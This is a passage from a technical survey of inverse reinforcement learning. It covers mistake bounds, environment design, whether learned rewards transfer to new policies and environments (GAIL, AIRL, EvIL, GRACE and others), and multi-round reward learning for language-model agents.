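For ten weights and ε = 0.1, the robot makes at most about 1,065 mistakes, even over a million tasks. Making ε ten times smaller raises this limit by only about 507. The limit is high because halving a volume in ten dimensions narrows the range for each weight by only about 7%, if the shrinkage is even in all directions.

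The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. The agent may go ten thousand tasks without a correction only because the tasks were alike, and it could still surprise the person on the next unusual one.

### How much better could a learner do?

In the worst case, every algorithm makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). In the proof, each task tests one weight. The robot can do nothing, for a value of zero, or take an option worth that weight plus a known bonus. The adversary sets the bonus so that the remaining range of possible values for the sum is centred on zero, which gives every learner roughly a 50% chance of being wrong. It does this for all d weights, halves the ranges, and starts again. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is only about 5 mistakes, compared with an upper bound of 1,065.

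In the closely related problem of *online inverse linear optimization*, a learner recommends an option from a menu each round and then sees the expert's best choice, even if the recommendation was good. The learner's total shortfall is how much worse its recommendations are than the expert's choices, by the expert's own standards, summed over all rounds. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gave two bounds on this shortfall, one that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and one that is exponential in d. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient method whose total shortfall is at most proportional to d, however many rounds there are. An AI system called Cogentic found that paper's main result. A month later, *Optimal and Efficient Online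 Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reduced the bound to less than 13√d, which no learner can improve by more than a constant factor.

These methods keep a single guess at the reward, rather than a shrinking set of candidates, and move it after each demonstration. They take longer steps in directions they have rarely explored than in familiar ones. Gupta and colleagues improved the rate by letting the algorithm lengthen its steps again in a familiar direction once the guess has moved far along it.

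If every mistake adds more than ε to the total shortfall, the number of mistakes is less than the total shortfall divided by ε. With no task reward, and after rescaling to the units of the ellipsoid bound, the newer result allows roughly 13d/ε mistakes, where d is the number of weights. For 100 weights and ε = 0.1, the newer bound is about 13,000 mistakes and the ellipsoid bound is about 121,000. With ten weights, the ellipsoid bound is slightly lower than the newer one. It is also much lower when ε is tiny, because it depends on ε only through a logarithm.

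### Learning from single trips

So far the person has demonstrated a complete policy. In practice they would show one trip and judge the robot by one trip. Amin and colleagues therefore count an error when the robot takes an action that is more than ε worse than the best one.

The person then demonstrates from the state where the robot made its mistake, as in a takeover. A fresh demonstration from the start of the task might never reach the problem. It could also be misleading, because a person who is unlucky on one trip may collect less reward than the robot did.

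One trip is a noisy sample of the person's policy, so a cut based on it could discard the true weights. The algorithm therefore collects a batch of errors, averages the demonstrations, and makes one cut. The bound on mistakes rises to about d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. Halving ε roughly quadruples this bound, whereas it added a fixed number of mistakes to the earlier one.

### Few mistakes with the wrong reward

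If an adversary sets the same task every round, the robot makes only one mistake and learns almost nothing about θ. Cai and colleagues likewise note that a learner can recommend about as well as the expert without identifying the objective.

Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause the robot to make another mistake, each of its reward weights is within ε of its true value. This condition is much stronger than a low mistake count, and a robot that can't choose its tasks has no way to ensure it.

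In a middle case, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the task reward. The best choice is R = −c, which cancels the current guess, c. Every policy then has the same value under the guess, so if the person clearly prefers one, the guess is wrong. With this choice, the learner can identify the reward after about d² log(d/ε) tasks. The remaining error is larger if the available policies are nearly alike, and a weight stays unknown if no policy can affect its feature.

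### Choosing the environment for each demonstration

Designers can often change an environment more cheaply than they can get another demonstration, for example by moving some furniture. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to choose what the expert demonstrates next. Their learner keeps a range of plausible rewards. In each round it looks for the environment T in which even the best compromise policy would lose the most, on average over those rewards:

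$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

Here V\* is the best possible value under reward R in environment T. The rule avoids environments where every policy does equally badly, because the loss there is close to zero.

In one test, an expert walked to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. When the maze stayed fixed, the expert always went to the same goal, so the learner never found the other two. The environment-design method added obstacles that sent the expert to other goals, and the learner found all three within three rounds of two demonstrations each. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all three.

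Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested neural-network rewards on harder simulated tasks. They trained new policies on the final reward in environments where the expert had never acted, so this tests both retraining and transfer. The table gives the average true reward, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. Every method saw 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
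|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing the new environments deliberately clearly helped in the maze. For the hopper and the half-cheetah, the whole benefit came from varying the environments. Behavioural cloning scored 130 on the swimmer without learning any reward, so good performance in a new environment doesn't prove that a reward has transferred.

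Kleine Buening and colleagues also tracked the score in the maze as demonstrations accumulated, using the environments available for demonstrations. With chosen environments, the score rose until about 25 demonstrations and then levelled off near 65. With only one environment, more demonstrations did not significantly improve the score.

### A guaranteed rate

The environment-design method had no theoretical guarantees, and the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues replaced its rule for choosing environments with one based on *information gain* and proved how fast the reward improves. In their setting, the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the learner picks from a fixed list of environments.

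The information gain of an environment measures how much one more round there would add, relative to what the learner already knows. In the house with two doors, the expert's choice depends on the sum of two advantages, that of door a over door b and that of room X over room Y. After the builder swaps the rooms, it depends on the first advantage minus the second. Suppose the learner has nine demonstrations from the old house and one from the swapped house. Another demonstration in the old house would add a ninth to its information about the sum, while one in the swapped house would double its information about the difference, so the learner should choose the swapped house. A house almost identical to the old one would also have a gain of only about a ninth.

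The information also depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so the algorithm begins with a warm-up. It rotates through the list until its reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice of environment. After that, it always picks the environment with the largest estimated gain.

With n rounds and m demonstrations per round, the worst loss across the listed environments is then at most on the order of

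$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n\,m}$$

up to logarithms, provided that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m isn't too large. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments on the list can reveal, and d_\* is a related quantity that also accounts for noise. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound.

Errors in averages usually shrink more slowly, as 1/√n, and so do errors in the reward weights. But for a Boltzmann chooser, the loss grows with the square of the error when the error is small. In the hallway with β = 1, the chooser loses about 0.004 points if it misjudges the advantage of door a by 0.2 points, and about 0.001 if it misjudges it by 0.1 (counting the bonus for randomness).

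The length of the list of environments affects only the warm-up. Simple rotation, by contrast, has a weaker guarantee that gets worse as the list grows, because it keeps returning to environments from which nothing more can be learned.

For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with n. This term measures how much the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. If the robot must leave the hallway at once in every listed house, more demonstrations won't show the value of waiting there. In a new house that allows waiting, the robot might wait forever or not wait at all. Only changing the list can fix this, for example by adding a house that allows waiting.

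### What the choice of environment saved

In the experiments, the benefit of actively choosing environments depended on how the environments differed. When they were equivalent, the choice made no difference. When all pairs differed to a similar degree, learners that rotated through the environments avoided the stalling seen in single-environment learners, and active choice was barely better than rotation. On 1,000 unseen environments, the worst losses were 0.029 for active choice and 0.032 for rotation.

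Active choice helped most when some environments on the list were much alike and others were unusual. The next table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations from such a list.

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 0.126 |
| Warm-up for a third of the rounds, then active choice | 0.136 |
| Environment design | 0.165 |
| Rotation | 0.196 |
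| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.244 |

Villin and colleagues found the largest reduction in demonstrations in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice from the first round needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. The warm-up, which the proof requires, made results worse in practice.

Choosing the whole sequence of environments in advance worked nearly as well on the uneven lists, but did worse than rotation in the mazes. The advantage in the mazes therefore seems to come from the cycle itself, in which the learner updates its reward before deciding what to ask next.

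The active rule often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A simulated Boltzmann expert wanders evenly in such a maze, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard unsolvable mazes as a waste of the expert's time. They are probably right about human experts, who may search for a way out or give up. Either behaviour would lead the model to infer a preference for certain squares.

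### What if the assumptions fail?

All these guarantees assume that the learner knows the relevant features and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. If the designer leaves out a relevant feature, such as the cat, the person's detours will seem to contradict each other, and the robot can keep making mistakes forever. In principle, the learner can detect that at least one assumption is false when the ellipsoid's volume falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4, but this could take a thousand mistakes.

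A designer can avoid choosing features by giving every state its own weight, but then d is the number of states, and the bounds become very large for realistic problems. Villin and colleagues did this in their experiments, which used environments with at most 49 states. For future work, they suggest taking features from a neural network.

The theories also make different assumptions about the expert. The ellipsoid algorithm needs demonstrations that are truly better than the robot's policy, and a single bad one can make it permanently discard the true weights. The information-gain method needs a Boltzmann expert with a known β, so its theory doesn't cover a perfectly consistent expert. If the expert is mildly mistaken about the goal, or more or less random than assumed, the bound on the loss gains a term proportional to the expert's own shortfall, and no amount of data removes it.

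Newer methods tolerate bad demonstrations better. The bound of Cai and colleagues needs only an expert whose choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation in each round. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, drops even this condition. If the expert's choices fall short of the best ones by a total of D, the learner's total shortfall relative to those choices is at most on the order of

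$$\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt D$$

If the expert loses a steady amount per round, D grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner's average shortfall relative to the expert still goes to zero, but the expert's own performance may be well below what the expert wants.

None of these guarantees covers an expert whose objective changes. If the family gets a second cat that likes company, the old demonstrations still count in full, and the ellipsoid may already have excluded the new weights. A method that never excludes a candidate, such as that of Gupta and colleagues, could in principle adapt to the new objective, but the bound on its total shortfall is proved only for a fixed objective.

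## Do rewards learned by neural networks still work when a new policy is trained on them?

Rewards learned by neural networks often don't work for a new policy. A reward can train one policy well and then fail to train a second, even in the same environment. Rewards tend to work better when they have to guide many different learners during recovery, or when designers restrict their form. Only a few experiments have tested such rewards in a changed environment, and the results vary a lot.

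### A reward fitted to the latest mistakes

In GAIL, if D is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, a common choice of reward is log D − log(1 − D). For an ideal classifier this equals

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

so the reward depends on what the learner does as well as on what the expert does.

Suppose the expert spends 5% of the time near the stove and an early version of the cup robot spends 40% of its time there. The reward for standing near the stove is then log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, and the robot learns to keep away. Once it also spends 5% of its time there, the reward is log 1, which is zero, so a new robot that starts out going to the stove would get no penalty.

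In states that neither the expert nor the current learner visits, the formula gives 0/0, so the reward is whatever the network happens to output. A new policy starts with nearly random actions, which take it to many such states. The first policy didn't have this problem because the classifier was trained on its early mistakes as it made them.

### EvIL's retraining test

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, ran the retraining test on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. For each robot, an expert trained on the true reward supplied 100 trajectories. They ran a GAIL-style method, kept only its final reward, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward.

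The new policies did badly in the environments that the demonstrations came from. On the ant, the true score was negative. On the other three robots, the policy stopped improving while still clearly worse than the expert. The same RL algorithm did much better on rewards from a modified version of the method, so a weak RL algorithm can't explain the whole failure.

The modified version, IRL++, makes four main changes:

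- The classifier trains on trajectories from every past policy, not just the latest one. In the stove example, the early visits would stay in the data and keep the penalty alive. This is close to adding up the gaps from all the rounds, as in the carpet-and-tile table.
- From time to time, the program throws away the learner and starts a new random one. It does this less often as training goes on.
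- Five classifiers train alongside five separate learners, and the reward is the classifiers' average. If one network gives a strangely high score to a state that its learner never visited, the other four dilute it.
- The loss is the learner's average reward minus the expert's, with a penalty that stops the network's output from changing too steeply.

Sapora and colleagues also measured how well the recovered reward correlated with the true one, on states that the learner visited.

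| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL-style IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| GAIL-style IRL with past trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| GAIL-style IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the biggest difference, which fits the explanation above that a reward stays useful for training new policies if it is repeatedly used to train them from scratch. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so a lack of capacity wasn't the problem. These correlations are only a rough guide, since potential-based shaping can change them greatly without changing which policy is best.

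Sapora and colleagues expect dual methods to pass the retraining test more easily because they optimise a policy fully for each new reward. The resets move IRL++ part of the way towards this. But the carpet-and-tile example also used a dual method, and its last reward was zero everywhere, so optimising fully in each round doesn't guarantee that the reward will pass the test.

### Evolving a reward that is quick to learn from

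Policies trained on the IRL++ rewards ended up much better, but learning was slow on the walker and the ant. A correct reward can still be hard to learn from, for example if it comes only at the end of a long trip. Shaping the reward with a potential function can help. In theory, when actions have predictable results, the ideal potential is the best policy's value function, because the best action then also has the highest immediate reward. In practice, an estimate of that function is accurate mainly in states that a good policy visits, and a new policy starts out visiting other states.

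The full EvIL method finds a potential by trial and error:

1. Make 64 copies of the network for the potential, each with small random changes to its weights.
2. For each copy, train a new policy on the recovered reward plus that copy's shaping term.
3. Score the copy by the area under the policy's learning curve, which is larger if the policy improves sooner.
4. Shift the network's weights towards the changes that scored well, and repeat.

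If θ stands for the weights, εᵢ for the random change to copy i and Aᵢ for its score, the shift in the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where N is the number of copies, σ the size of the changes and α the step size.

With 300 repetitions, this takes 19,200 training runs, each covering only the early part of training. Sapora and colleagues accept that the method makes sense only with a simulator that needs little compute. New policies matched or beat the expert on the hopper and the humanoid, and on the ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the ordinary IRL reward. Using the expert's value function as the potential helped on the ant but hindered training on the other three robots.

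The learning curves in step 3 use the recovered reward because the true one is unknown. The search therefore makes the recovered reward faster to learn from, but it can't detect errors in that reward.

They also tried two kinds of transfer. In one, a random action replaced the policy's choice 5% of the time. In the other, each robot came in ten variants with different limb sizes and joint ranges. New policies trained on the shaped reward did better than those trained on the unshaped IRL++ reward, and both did better than behavioural cloning. The physical changes were moderate, with the hopper's foot length varying by about 10% either way and the ant's leg sizes by a little under 40%.

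### Earlier successes with AIRL

Earlier work had found more encouraging results with larger changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, which resembles GAIL but gives the classifier a special form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The formula includes the learner's action probability π(a|s), so the network f doesn't have to represent it. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 50% everywhere, but f now equals log π_E(a|s). This varies with the state and action, so the final network still contains information about the expert.

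On its own, though, log π_E is tied to the old dynamics. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts,

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

and keeps only g as the reward. The potential h is there to absorb the shaping.

In the house with two doors, the expert chooses door a 73% of the time, so log π_E is about −0.31 for door a and −1.31 for door b. Only the next state differs between the two choices, so h must be one point higher in room X than in room Y. In either room, there is nothing left to choose and no next state, so f is log 1 = 0 and g equals h. The recovered reward is therefore one point higher in X than in Y, so a robot trained on it would pick the correct door after the builder swaps the rooms.

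Like any state-only reward, g would be wrong if the expert were avoiding a heavy door. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are linked. Cao and colleagues' result has the same last two conditions.

AIRL was tested in two changed environments. In one, a maze wall was moved so that the old route no longer worked. In the other, a simulated ant's two front legs were shrunk and disabled, so it had to turn and crawl with its hind legs. A new ant policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The GAIL policy, reused without retraining, scored −59. AIRL's reward was good enough to get the ant moving, but far from equivalent to the true reward.

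*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) repeated both kinds of test and added a new method, EAIRL. EAIRL lets the reward depend on actions and uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens next, as the potential. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Changed maze | Ant with disabled legs |
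|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.0 | 433 |
| EAIRL | −7.0 | 348 |
| AIRL, states only | −8.1 | 176 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −19.3 | 46 |

On the ant, state-only AIRL reached about 41% of the score for the true reward, the same share as in the original experiment. Qureshi and colleagues say it fell short because a state-only reward, unlike the true reward, cannot penalise violent movements, and the ant sometimes flipped over.

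In the same study, state-only AIRL learned the reward that transferred better, but its policy copied the expert less well. On the ordinary ant, that policy scored 271, compared with 646 for the version with actions and 935 for the expert.

### How solid are the AIRL results?

Later attempts to repeat AIRL's results have had mixed success. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a rerun of AIRL that couldn't match the published performance. In *oIRL* (2020), policies trained on AIRL's reward scored 134 on an ant with one shortened leg, but −12 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an ant test in which a new policy failed to relearn from the reward, and suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have made relearning easier.

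Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame poor transfer on the choice of RL algorithm instead. They recommend using an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's data to recover the reward, and one that reuses old data to train the new policy. They report much better transfer with this combination. Their theoretical case for AIRL is weaker because it treats the dynamics as random, with some chance of moving from any state to any other, whereas a walking robot can only move directly to states close to its current one.

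EvIL's negative result doesn't directly contradict the AIRL experiments. EvIL started from a GAIL-style classifier without AIRL's separate potential, and it compared new policies with the expert. AIRL looked successful mainly because the alternatives failed completely. A reward would fail by EvIL's standard if a new policy trained on it reached 41% of the achievable score.

BC-IRL, a method from 2023, adjusts the reward so that the policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. A classifier reward, by contrast, only has to separate the expert from the current learner. EvIL searches for a potential in a similar way to BC-IRL, but it optimises the speed of learning.

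### SAILOR: searching with a learned reward

A reward can be useful even if no new policy is trained on it. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, use one to correct a robot's plans while it is working. They start with a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into a plan of several actions, and train it by behavioural cloning. They also train three other networks on a mixture of expert demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. A *world model* predicts the results of actions, a reward model scores how expert-like the predicted states are, and a critic estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan.

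At each step, the base policy proposes eight actions. The program samples 256 small corrections to this plan and runs each corrected plan through the world model. With z for the predicted states and k for the length of the plan, a plan's score is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{h}\,\mathrm{RM}(z_{t+h})+\gamma^{k}\,V(z_{t+k})$$

where RM is the reward model and V the critic. The program samples new corrections close to the best ones, repeats this six times, carries out the first action and plans again.

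The base policy first collects about 20% of the allowed experience to give the other networks data to learn from. Then the full system acts for 3,500 steps per round, and the networks update on the old and new data. Every ten rounds, the program takes 64 recent trajectories, runs the search in each state, and trains the base policy to copy the actions the search selects. This *distillation* is like DAgger with the search procedure in place of the human expert, so training needs no new human data after the first demonstrations.

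Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and fitting a tool into a slot, with three sizes of demonstration set per task. SAILOR did better than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations on all 12 tasks. On three tasks, they gave the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations, up to 200, but its success rate levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's. A GAIL-like method that updated the diffusion policy by RL also did worse than SAILOR, even with five times as much interaction. SAILOR's success rate fell when they removed the distillation, the initial data collection or the expert data for the world model, so the gain doesn't come from the reward alone.

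They also checked whether a more extensive search would exploit errors in the reward. Raising the number of sampled corrections from 256 to 2,048 didn't lower the success rate. This is reassuring for SAILOR's own use of the reward, but it is a much weaker test than retraining. The search only makes small changes to a sensible plan, looks eight steps ahead, and subtracts a penalty when its critics' estimates disagree. A new policy could drift much further from the demonstrations.

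None of the main experiments trains a new policy from scratch on the final reward or moves the reward to a changed environment. Moving it would be awkward because the reward model takes the world model's internal states as input, not camera images. A robot with different dynamics would need a new world model, and the old reward model might not score the new model's states correctly.

### Rewards for large robot policies

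Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, avoid the fading classifier by fixing the reward before RL begins. They work with π0.5, a large vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. A much smaller policy learns the same task by behavioural cloning, and the reward is

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid s)\big)$$

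where π_BC is the small cloned policy before any RL, p gives every action the same probability, and α sets the scale. This is close to the starting reward of Xu and colleagues. The small network's design makes it fall back to p in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is about zero. In familiar states, expert-like actions earn a positive reward and others a negative one, which draws the robot back towards the demonstrations.

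RL then improves the small policy, and the robot carries out the average of the small policy's action and π0.5's action. The table gives the failure rate on six simulated tasks, averaged over all of RL training and calculated from the medians of five runs. "Success-based reward" means RL with the same small policy and demonstrations, but with a reward that only encourages finishing quickly.

| Task | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with ten times the demonstrations | RL, learned reward | RL, success-based reward |
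|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 16% | – | 6% | 36% |
| Coffee | 22% | 10% | 5% | 62% |
| Mug cleanup | 32% | 24% | 21% | 82% |
| Threading | 86% | 98% | 21% | 97% |
| Nut assembly | 78% | 46% | 72% | 99% |
| Hammer cleanup | 2% | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The biggest gain was on threading, where the success rate rose from 14% to 92% by the end of training. On nut assembly, RL with the learned reward made little progress, and adding demonstrations helped more. ResFit, which learns corrections to π0.5 from a success-based reward, did slightly better than RL with the learned reward on coffee and mug cleanup but much worse on threading. A real arm pushed a cube along a track almost perfectly after about 28 minutes of practice with the learned reward. With an equal amount of extra demonstration data instead, π0.5 reached only about 50%.

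The learned reward explains only part of the policy's good results. The method also penalises the policy for straying from its cloned version, and the success-based comparison has no such penalty. In simulation, episodes end when the robot succeeds, and Scherer and colleagues describe a way to keep the reward negative so that the robot has an incentive to finish. The robot therefore gets some information about the goal from outside the demonstrations.

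The reward also never changes, so this is one pass of recovery and improvement, not a repeated cycle. The reward scores how closely the policy matches the demonstrator, including any hesitation, and because log π depends on the old dynamics, the reward does too. The experiments improve a policy in the setting where the reward was learned and don't test whether the reward would work elsewhere.

### GRACE: a reward written as code

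*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward network with a Python program. A language model reads some expert and random trajectories and writes a set of candidate reward functions. In each of up to 100 generations, the model revises candidates based on their code and states they scored wrongly, and the algorithm keeps the versions that best separate expert states from the others. The algorithm can also train a policy on the best reward and add that policy's behaviour as new negative examples.

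They tested the rewards by training policies on them and comparing these with policies trained on the true reward, which is the control a retraining test needs. The next table shows success rates on some of the 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task, and GAIL used 2,000.

| Level | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
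| Go to a given door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Policies trained on GRACE's reward sometimes outperformed those trained on the true reward, because the true reward is given only for success, while the generated code can also reward progress towards it. The comparison with GAIL somewhat favours GRACE, because GRACE's code read the type and colour of each object directly from the grid, while GAIL's reward model had to work from images.

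Sapora and colleagues invented the three levels marked "new" so that the language model couldn't have seen them before. GRACE did no better than the true reward on any of them. Because there are only three, and training on the true reward also nearly failed on two, it's hard to tell how much the other results depend on the model's prior knowledge.

The BabyAI rewards came from fixed data, without feedback from a learner. Only the experiments with simulated walking robots used the full loop, adding learner data ten times. In those experiments, policies trained on GRACE's rewards scored 2,143 on the hopper and 5,707 on the ant, while policies trained on the true reward scored 2,212 and 6,239. On the humanoid, GAIL with 200 demonstrations did better than GRACE, probably because long lists of joint positions are hard for a language model to interpret.

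The BabyAI rewards separated expert states from random ones perfectly on held-out data, but some were still wrong. The code often ignored the required order in a level where the robot must open two doors in sequence. In the sorting level, it sometimes rewarded picking up both objects and dropping them anywhere. Random behaviour rarely comes close enough to success to expose such errors, but a trained policy would. Sapora and colleagues suggest adding the policy's attempts as negative examples, which is a good reason to repeat the cycle.

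When one program had to cover many BabyAI tasks, the language model wrote many new functions in the first ten generations and then mostly reused them. One function that summarises the goals became widely used after the model reorganised the code around generation 30. This reuse is a form of generality across tasks, but all of those tasks had supplied demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the functions would shorten the work on a task without demonstrations.

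People can also check a reward written as code before training on it. For the task of setting a timer in an Android clock app, GRACE generated a reward that gives the full score as soon as the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer is running. A designer who wants the timer to start can find this condition in the code and change it.

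## What happens over successive rounds when language models learn a reward from demonstrations?

When a language model learns a reward from demonstrations over several rounds, its behaviour usually improves a lot in the first round or two and then levels off or gets worse. As in Abbeel and Ng's cycle, the demonstrations stay the same, so later rounds bring no new information about the expert. The learned rewards are useful for choosing among a model's answers, sometimes on tasks outside the reward's training data. There is very little evidence on whether they could be used to train a new model from scratch.

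The usual alternative is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a form of behavioural cloning that trains a model to predict each next token of the demonstrations. A learned reward could in principle do more because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, it lets a model depart from the demonstrations in ways that still serve the inferred intent.

### InversePRM: two rounds in a text game

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) runs the cycle on ALFWorld, a text game set in a house. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, and the game returns a description of what happened. The model has 30 turns to finish.

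The method, InversePRM, uses 10,000 expert demonstrations and a small language model that has already had some fine-tuning. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model plays the game, and the program adds its moves to a pile that holds the moves of all earlier versions.
2. A second network learns to separate the expert's moves from the pile.
3. RL trains the model to choose actions that the second network scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the previous round's model.

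The second network is a *process reward model*, which scores every step instead of only the final result. Its output is the action value Q(s,a) for the current model, and the classifier works on differences between these values:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current model would take there. Suppose picking up the mug has a value of 3 and the model's next action has a value of 2. With γ = 1, the reward for picking up the mug is the difference, 1, and the classifier gives that move a 73% probability of being an expert move. Training raises this difference for expert moves and lowers it for others. Because Q already includes later rewards, the RL step only has to compare actions one turn at a time.

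The model's early mistakes stay in the accumulated data, so the penalty for them remains after the model stops making them. EvIL kept past trajectories for the same reason.

The next table gives success rates on tasks the model had not seen in training. The last column shows results for SFT on the same demonstrations.

| Tasks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Expert | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
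| All | 64.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 63.4% |
| Clean an object | 74.2% | 96.8% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
| Heat an object | 69.6% | 73.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| Move two objects | 35.3% | 35.3% | 64.7% | 94.1% | 29.4% |

(Choudhury gives the number of test tasks as 134 in one place and 136 in another. Only 134 fits the percentages.)

The first round solved 24 more tasks and the second about 5 more, a gain small enough to be chance. Some of the slowdown was inevitable, because the first round had already closed about two-thirds of the gap to the expert. But the second round nearly doubled the success rate at moving two objects, which the first hadn't changed at all. That rate was still far below the expert's.

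SFT did much worse than InversePRM when trained on the same demonstrations, which Choudhury attributes to compounding error. InversePRM trains by playing the game and learns from its own mistakes. Unlike DAgger, it needs no expert to label the new states it reaches.

The expert is a language model that Choudhury trained in earlier work with feedback from GPT-4o, which had access to information hidden from the player. It can supply thousands of demonstrations in a consistent style and belongs to the same model family as the learner, so the learner can probably imitate it fairly closely. Human players would be less consistent and might rely on knowledge that a small model lacks.

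These results measure the policy, so the unfamiliar tasks show that the model works in new rooms, but not that the reward would. Q describes the future under one particular policy, so a different policy would need new values. The difference r(s,a) is more portable, but the experiments don't train a new model on it or use it in a game with different rules.

The closest thing to a test of the reward is *best-of-N* selection, in which the model proposes several actions each turn and the program takes the one with the highest Q. With the first round's Q, selection raised the starting model's success rate from 64.9% to 69.0% and the first-round model's from 82.8% to 88.0%, so the same reward was more useful when the model proposed better actions. After the second round, selection added little.

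Choudhury also found a problem with AgentPRM, a related method that learns from success and failure instead of demonstrations. In one long training run, the learned reward kept rising while the success rate fell from 82% to 70%. An ensemble of reward models trained on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all the models' scores rose too.

### What happens after more rounds?

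Two rounds are too few to show the long-run trend. *From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou et al., 2024) tests a similar method, StepAgent, for up to nine rounds. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the model proposes its own action, and a classifier learns to distinguish it from the expert's. The classifier's score is then used as the reward for RL. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, performance rose until the seventh round and then declined. A variant that compares the actions directly, without a separate reward network, peaked after three rounds.

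Deng and colleagues suggest that the model's actions become too similar to the expert's to provide a useful contrast. They argue theoretically that the model's behaviour should converge to the expert's, but the argument assumes that each update reduces the distance between them. But a classifier trained on near-identical examples may learn accidental differences, and RL would then push the model in arbitrary directions.

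StepAgent also improved on SFT in ALFWorld, scoring 76.1% against 67.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model. This gain is smaller than InversePRM's. The experts and models differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but one likely reason is that StepAgent's model only acts from states on the expert's path, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

### SPIN: stopping when the model matches the data

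An earlier method makes the stopping point explicit. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which needs no separate reward network. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in the demonstration set. The next model then learns to make the demonstrated answers more likely, relative to the current model, and the current model's own answers less likely. The implicit reward for response y to prompt x is

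$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}$$

where p_t is the model in round t and λ controls how cautious the update is. If training finds the best possible solution, the new model is

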